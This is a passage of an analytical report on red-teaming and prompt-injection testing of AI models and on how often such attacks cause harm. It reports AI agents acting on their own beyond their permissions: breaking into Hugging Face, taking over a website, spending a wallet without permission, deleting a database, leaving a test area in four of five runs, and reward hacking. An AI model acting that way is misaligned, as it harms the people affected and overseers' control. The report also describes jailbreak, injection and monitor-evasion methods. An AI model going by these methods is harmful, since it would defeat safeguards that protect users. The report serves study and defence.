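These roles could conflict. Gray Swan might lose an important customer if the committee delayed a profitable release, which would be a reason for leniency. But demanding more outside tests could bring Gray Swan more work. The conflict also matters to OpenAI's competitors, because they let Gray Swan examine their models, sometimes before release, while Gray Swan's chief scientist sits on OpenAI's board.

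There are also reasons to have someone like Kolter in the position. A committee that judges attack tests needs a member who understands them, and many people with that knowledge have ties to AI companies. He is one of four members and can't decide alone. Gray Swan's published contests don't suggest favouritism towards OpenAI either. Participants couldn't see which model they were attacking, and Anthropic's models did best in the 2026 study.

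The usual safeguards are to disclose such an interest publicly and to have the director withdraw from decisions that affect it. Link's announcement of the funding round lists OpenAI among the companies that use Gray Swan and quotes Kolter, but doesn't mention his seat on OpenAI's board. Wing Venture Capital mentions the seat as an advantage for Gray Swan, and Forbes reports both roles. None of the three mentions a rule about when Kolter must step aside. OpenAI may well have one, but it would reassure outsiders more if they could read its terms.

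### Selling defences and publishing attacks

Companies that sell security benefit when their customers are afraid. Snyk credits Invariant Labs with discovering and naming "tool poisoning", an attack that hides instructions in the description of a tool an agent uses. Invariant Labs also sold a guardrail for agents. Gray Swan published nanoGCG around the time the company launched. Link warns that every AI system is "an open attack surface until proven otherwise".

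Published attacks still deserve more trust than claims about defences in one respect. Anyone with the code and a suitable model can check whether an attack works, but no finite number of failed attacks proves that a defence will hold. Commercial interests are more likely to distort claims about how often criminals use an attack and how much damage it does, which laboratory demonstrations can't establish.

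Keeping attacks secret can create a different conflict, because a company that sells its knowledge of weaknesses others don't know about has less reason to help everyone fix them. Gray Swan tells potential customers that most of the attacks it tests with are not public. Developers who sponsor the Arena's contests presumably learn how people broke their models, but a small company that uses an open model may not.

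OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the question of whether a model developer should own a testing tool that its competitors' customers use. OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Webster and D'Angelo promise that the free version will continue to support other developers' models. Promptfoo remains under the MIT licence, so anyone can inspect the code and continue a separate version. This gives some protection against biased tests, though someone would have to keep the separate version up to date.

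## How do AI developers and governments use attack tests?

Before releasing a model, a developer may let outside testers attack it and then publish some of the results in a system card. If the testers find a weakness, the developer can repair the software, train the model further or postpone the release. Sometimes the developer reports the weakness and releases the model anyway.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

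In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, had early access, which it used to study the system's design. CAISI's experts later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The experts got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

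The attack needed both conventional software flaws and a model that could be misled by planted text, so a test of the model alone or an ordinary security review would probably have missed it. But early access did not keep the flaws out of the released product. The 50% figure is also a poor guide to the danger for a typical customer, since few attackers have a government team's skills or its knowledge of the system.

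### Testing with the safeguards opened up

The UK AI Security Institute began a longer test in May 2025. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find a monitor's mistakes faster. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the experts could test the others separately, and it stopped banning their accounts.

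The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In some configurations, for example, harmful material could enter or leave the system without passing through moderation. OpenAI fixed some problems in the product's code and others in the way it enforced its policies. It also trained its classifiers further and tested its monitors on the universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

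According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the attack was ready. This argument is reasonable, although an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts would set off fewer flags on each. OpenAI describes repairs but no postponed release, and does not tie the collaboration to a particular launch.

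The institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a rise from minutes for one model to several hours for another released about six months later, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Expert time is easier to interpret than a success rate because it estimates how much work an attack takes. But it depends on who the experts are and what access they have, and an automated method such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking could make an old estimate misleading.

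### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American institute has changed its name twice. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name and describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. The latest change fits an executive order from late September 2026 that, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

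In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can measure what the models can do, and therefore how much damage a successful jailbreak might allow. To find out how hard a model is to jailbreak, testers have to attack it with its safeguards in place, as the British institute did.

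All of these agreements are voluntary, and the institute had no permanent legal standing in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In August the White House completed another voluntary framework, for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what results would count as dangerous or what would happen to a model that produced them.

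The administration also planned in October to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might give test results more influence over policy, but it might also make it harder for the testers to report findings the White House doesn't want to hear.

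### What Reflection tested before releasing Beam

Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026, along with the weights of its Beam model. To test indirect prompt injection, it adapted two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, to its own agent software, Mirror, and called the adapted versions MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn. In each attempt, the agent came across a planted message while working on an ordinary task. The messages all followed the same template, written as if the user were asking the agent to do something else first, such as forward a security code.

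Reflection ran the tests with and without a short policy in Mirror's standing instructions. The policy tells the model to treat tool output as data and to take instructions only from the user. It prevented most of the attacks that succeeded without it, though Beam completed one fewer of MirrorDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The policy also helped other developers' models, by different amounts. On MirrorDyn, the attack success rate against Inkling 1T fell from 45.4% to 4.6%, while attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still succeeded 11.6% of the time.

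These results show that the policy stops a familiar, unchanging attack with very little downside. They are poor evidence of whether it would stop an attacker who knows the policy and writes attacks to evade it. Nasr and colleagues had already defeated two similar defences this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* limits its claim to one fixed attack in Mirror.

Reflection therefore also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, its automated attacker. Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. For biological and chemical weapons, a judge program scored each answer against a list of necessary details, and an attack succeeded only if the answer earned about 70% of the points. This is a stricter test than asking whether the model tried to comply. Few attempts succeeded, and Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios. (The report gives 50 scenarios for each kind of weapon,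 but its breakdowns by subject add up to 150.)

Shade did better in the other areas, which included cyberattacks, propaganda and planted instructions. Single attempts again rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find an attack that worked in most scenarios. Reflection released Beam anyway and said it would work on these areas next.

It also paid two firms, Handshake and Mercor, for 1,500 hours of human red teaming, and used the failures from earlier rounds to train the model. Its own staff made more than 2,000 further attempts over 96 hours.

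Test results mean something different for a model with public weights. Anyone who runs Beam can delete the policy from the prompt or retrain the model to stop refusing, and Reflection can't recall downloaded copies. Resistance to planted instructions still protects a company that uses Beam as intended, but jailbreak resistance offers much less protection against a capable criminal with his own copy, so the model's capabilities matter more.

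Reflection judged the risk of cyberattacks using Beam to be "Limited", based mainly on the model's capabilities. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios. Reflection also considered how little Beam adds to the tools attackers already have, and how much defenders gain from an open model.

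### Why the results can't be ranked

The table sets Beam's results beside three that appeared earlier. "Safeguards" means protection added around the model, beyond its own training.

| System | Attack | Attempts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Fixed message, MirrorDojo | 949 | Off | 3.1% succeeded |
| Beam | Fixed message, MirrorDojo | 949 | Policy in prompt | 0.3% succeeded |
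| Beam | Fixed message, MirrorDyn | 560 | Off | 3.6% succeeded |
| Beam | Fixed message, MirrorDyn | 560 | Policy in prompt | 0.0% succeeded |
| Beam | Shade, biological and chemical weapons | Up to 200 per scenario | Not stated | Fewer than half of scenarios broken |
| Beam | Shade, other areas | Up to 200 per scenario | Not stated | Most scenarios breakable |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI's combined attack | Not stated | On | About 50% succeeded |
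| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, copied contest scenarios | Not stated | Off | Under 4% succeeded |
| Claude with Anthropic's final classifier | Paid human testers | 198,000 | On | One serious weakness |

The similar rates for Beam and GPT-5.6 come from different tests. Beam faced one fixed message, while GPT-5.6 faced a trained attacker whose earlier attacks had been used to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if it got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions, while CAISI counted a single hijacked session as a success.

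A model can also resist a fixed attack every time but often fail against varied ones. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, resisted the message in all 949 MirrorDojo attempts. But in Gray Swan's 15-attack benchmark, attacks on the related Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 64.7% of the time. The difference between versions seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Even a single company's attacker may be more effective against some models than others. Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, which could make it less effective on Beam because it wasn't trained on Beam's weaknesses. However, attacks developed on robust models have often worked well on weaker ones, so the attacker might instead be more effective on Beam. Scores also depend on the surrounding software. Mirror cuts each tool's output to 2,000 characters, among other changes, so Reflection warns against comparing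 its MirrorDojo scores with published AgentDojo scores.

### Common names for attacks

Testers have begun to share a vocabulary. One source is NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an association of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The list's 2025 edition puts prompt injection first.

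Suppose a planted email makes an assistant send a private file to a stranger. NIST would classify this as indirect prompt injection that violates privacy. An analyst using ATLAS would break the attack into stages, from getting the text to the model to taking the file out. A developer using OWASP's list would also consider "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than its task requires, and ask why the assistant could email strangers at all.

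Sources don't always use the terms the same way. OWASP treats a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, while Nasr and colleagues separate the two. Gray Swan's cyber test of Beam used the ATT&CK catalogue for another purpose, as a source of hacking techniques that Shade tried to get the model to explain.

Tests with the same name can also differ in how many attempts an attacker gets and what counts as success. NIST runs a consortium of about 280 organisations that might settle these questions. In May 2026 it set up task groups on testing and on the science of measurement. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium, which dates from 2024, had not made its meetings or achievements public.

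### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to run attack tests. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must carry out and document adversarial testing, a rule that has applied to new models since August 2025. Companies may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and under it they should generally use independent outside evaluators as well. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part, but it doesn't require attack tests. At the federal level, American companies take part by choice. Several of them signed commitments at the White House in September 2026 that cover internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight, TechRadar reports.

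### Gray Swan's public record

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which puts many models through the same tests. It opened with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, covering nine areas of risk. Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result. The tracker makes results easier to compare because one organisation chooses the attacks and counts the successes for every model.

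The percentages are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, while the prompt injection benchmark allows 15. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports.

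Some benchmarks involve no attacker. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing its task. Agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result against planted instructions. A good result in one area therefore doesn't imply a good result in another. Results also depend on the test conditions. When Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise that it could solve within the permitted area, Beam stayed inside in all five runs, but it left the area in four of five when the only solution lay outside.

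Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. This is a better arrangement than the one for Beam's Shade tests, which Reflection commissioned, but a conflict of interest remains because several of the developers on the tracker are also Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan is also releasing 12 more safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose model had the worst result for prompt injection. That result is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't inflate the scores of companies it works with.

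Because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, developers can't train their models on them, but outsiders can't repeat the tests either. By contrast, Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluations and training tools launched on the same day, is public. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that anyone can download it and lists Reflection among the contributors. Outsiders can check a public test for mistakes or bias, but a high score may mean only that a developer trained its model on the questions.

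## How often do these attacks cause harm outside tests?

Contests and commissioned tests measure what invited attackers can do, but not how often criminals attack AI systems or with what result. For years, many security professionals thought such attacks hardly ever happened.

### The sceptical case

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, healthcare and government. All 28 called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five claimed a working knowledge of the attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to protect their models. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by mistake.) One analyst worried more about phishing emails and malware, and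 thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoned training data, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical attacks such as the printed eyeglass frames.

These interviews measured how prepared organisations were for attacks, not how much harm attacks caused. An organisation that can't detect attacks is unlikely to know that it has suffered one, so the analyst's lack of concern is weak evidence that attacks were rare.

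For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that criminals had used for decades.

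Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers who count only queries overlook the cost of human labour. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, so an attacker who fools one model still has to get past the rest.

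The phishing sample would have missed any page that completely fooled the detector, because pages confidently judged harmless never reached the pile of doubtful cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their title's claim. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that some supposedly real-world cases, many of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, were academics' demonstrations, and that it isn't clear who would carry out such attacks for gain.

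Later events support the narrow claim about gradients. In the published misuse cases, attackers mostly lied to a model in ordinary language, which takes less effort than any gradient search. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, because outsiders rarely have access to their gradients. Attackers do target AI models, however, and chatbots let them do so by typing a sentence. The list that Kumar's organisations chose from in 2020 included neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection.

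The harm from these attacks is easier to judge if demonstrated flaws, attempted attacks and confirmed losses are kept separate. A researcher who shows that an assistant could leak files has demonstrated a flaw. A criminal who plants an instruction has attempted an attack, even if no model obeys it. A loss is confirmed only when the victim, or someone else with access to the records, establishes what happened.

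### Jailbreaks in circulation

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most shared only one, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts worked on about 95% of the forbidden questions put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

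OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of about 71% of the jailbreaks to below 10%. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, so the update had evidently blocked familiar wording more than the underlying technique.

More recent research has focused more on the quality of jailbreaks than on their number. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from GitHub 1.3%. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, while toxic replies had become less common. It concluded that human ingenuity has a practical limit. That seems premature, because skilled attackers have little reason to appear in a public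 dataset, and a simple lie can be enough to jailbreak a model.

None of this measures harm. A shared prompt may have thousands of users or none, and many people jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity or to get fiction that the developer forbids.

### EchoLeak and other demonstrated flaws

In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. According to Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a single email from an outsider could have made Copilot leak confidential information without the recipient clicking on anything. Infostart describes this as a possible attack and names no victim.

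Collard (2026), an executive at the security company KnowBe4, calls EchoLeak a "devastating reality" in *Beware the poisoned prompt*. The flaw was serious, but a demonstration of it isn't evidence that it caused harm outside tests.

Researchers keep finding flaws of this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one of the targets was Claude for Chrome. These were also demonstrations, so they show that the products were vulnerable but not how many criminals had found the same weaknesses.

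### Instructions planted on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, across 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site owners had placed about 81% of the injections.

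Two specialised search engines brought the total to 15,387. The table gives their apparent aims; some injections count under more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, site or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
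| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions appear to be part of a dispute between site owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models obeyed such instructions when summarising a page. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. It fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

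These figures suggest that a program reading pages at random would encounter an injection about once in 124,000 pages and, even at 8% compliance, follow one about once in 1.5 million. This rough estimate may understate the risk because criminals don't place their text at random. They can push a page up the search results or email the text to a chosen victim. A search for familiar phrases will also miss attackers who avoid them.

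Google scanned similar data and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. The category it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the number of cases. One operator can put the same text on a thousand pages, so the increase might come from very few people. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that another company, Forcepoint, found instructions meant to make agents send money through PayPal or Stripe. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. A TechForge article (2026), by contrast, opened by claiming that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents.

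The security company Zscaler later found websites with instructions for coding agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models paid. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested. This is therefore an attempted fraud with no confirmed victim.

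Well-known companies plant instructions too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions. The company said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to the article. The prompts alone don't prove that any agent handed over the data.

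The clearest example of a successful attack outside security tests was harmless. Jason Gibson, a historian at Alcorn State University, hid a line of white text in an online exam question, telling any AI model to mention Madagascar. According to Infostart, 32 of 35 students' answers mentioned it. Nobody knows which models the students used, but the result suggests that hidden instructions can work very well when a user pastes in a document and doesn't check the answer.

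### Misuse that developers and security companies describe

A criminal who gets help from a model that never refuses has misused it but hasn't attacked it. The most relevant cases are therefore those in which someone had to get past a refusal.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers deceived Claude by presenting the intrusions as legitimate security testing. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and breached a small number of them. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders have to rely largely on the company's account.

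The best-documented dispute over losses concerns Mexico. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, said that a hacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so if the number is right, the records presumably include companies, dead people or duplicates. Anthropic confirmed that the user had jailbroken Claude and said it had banned the accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). But the tax authority found no sign of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had identified no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

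Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* recounts Gambit's April technical report, which described nine breached agencies and a small group of attackers who also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit says the attackers needed 40 minutes to jailbreak Claude, which still refused some later requests. Gambit's detailed evidence makes a large theft plausible, and clean access logs don't rule one out, since an intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee. But the company that holds the conversation logs has confirmed only the jailbreak.

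The security company Straiker alleges that criminals used Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America after posing as an authorised red team. Anthropic revoked a stolen credential the attackers had used, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. The institutions are targets, not confirmed victims, and no one has independently checked the claim for all 400.

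Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russia-linked campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic warns that it chose notable and novel cases, which "aren’t typical misuse". Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no overall figures, so nobody can calculate a rate from its examples.

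Official reports have begun to appear, but they don't always show whether anyone manipulated a model. India's cyber-response agency, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 of AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Spain's data protection agency received its first notification of a breach reportedly carried out by an AI agent, which changed personal data and gained access to invoices, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*. The investigation was still under way. These reports are good evidence that criminals use AI, but they don't establish that the criminals had to jailbreak it.

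### Agents that nobody manipulated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. They planned the break-in themselves, and it went undetected for more than a week, according to Al Bayan's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يستولون على موقع إلكتروني ألماني*, which cites Reuters. Although the agents broke into a real company, this wasn't an adversarial attack, because no outsider had planted an instruction or written a jailbreak. A filter for planted text wouldn't have prevented it.

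The same is true of some less serious incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model spent tokens from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission, although the tokens were for a test network and had little value (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds while trying to fix a credential problem. The hosting company later recovered the data (ITPro, *Nine seconds was all it took*).

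An AI agent's own mistake can look like the result of an attack. If an agent deletes a database, it may have misjudged the task or followed an instruction hidden in a file. Investigators need a record of everything the agent read to tell which happened.

### Why the true rate is unknown

Many victims may never notice an attack. A successful injection can leave the user with a normal-looking answer, which the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' contest required. A company may also discover a leak without connecting it to its AI assistant.

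The companies that run the models hold most of the evidence and don't have to publish it. Al Bayan, again citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for other agents. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks and kept it quiet while the company dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

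Security companies have the opposite incentive, because alarm helps them sell products. Zscaler, Forcepoint, Gambit and Straiker may all be right about what they found, but they chose where to look and what to announce. Opinion surveys measure how worried people are rather than how often attacks cause harm. In a World Economic Forum survey cited by Collard, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk.

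Even a perfect list of public cases would be hard to interpret. Suppose one victim in ten notices an attack and one in five of those reports it. Each published case then stands for 50 attacks. If better logs allow one victim in five to notice, the number of published cases doubles although the number of attacks hasn't changed. (These proportions are invented; nobody knows the real ones.)

### What an incident report would have to record

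A CVE number such as EchoLeak's identifies a flaw but doesn't show how often anyone exploited it. A useful incident report would first state who manipulated the model: its user, a third party who planted text, or nobody. It would also give the dates of the attack and its discovery, the model version, the active safeguards, and the tools and data the agent could reach. Investigators would also need the text the agent read and a log of its actions, both stored where the agent can't alter them.

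The report should separate what the attacker attempted from what the victim lost, in money, records or hours of interrupted service, and identify who confirmed the loss. It should also record how the victim found out, such as through a filter that caught the attack or a customer who noticed it months later, because this helps show how well the defences worked. Researchers could study confidential details under controlled access, since publishing a working attack would help imitators.

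To allow an incident rate to be calculated, developers would also have to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, how many of those involve outside material and how many attacks their filters block. The count of blocked attacks leaves out those the filters miss. Developers could estimate these better by regularly checking a random sample of sessions, including those that raised no alarm.
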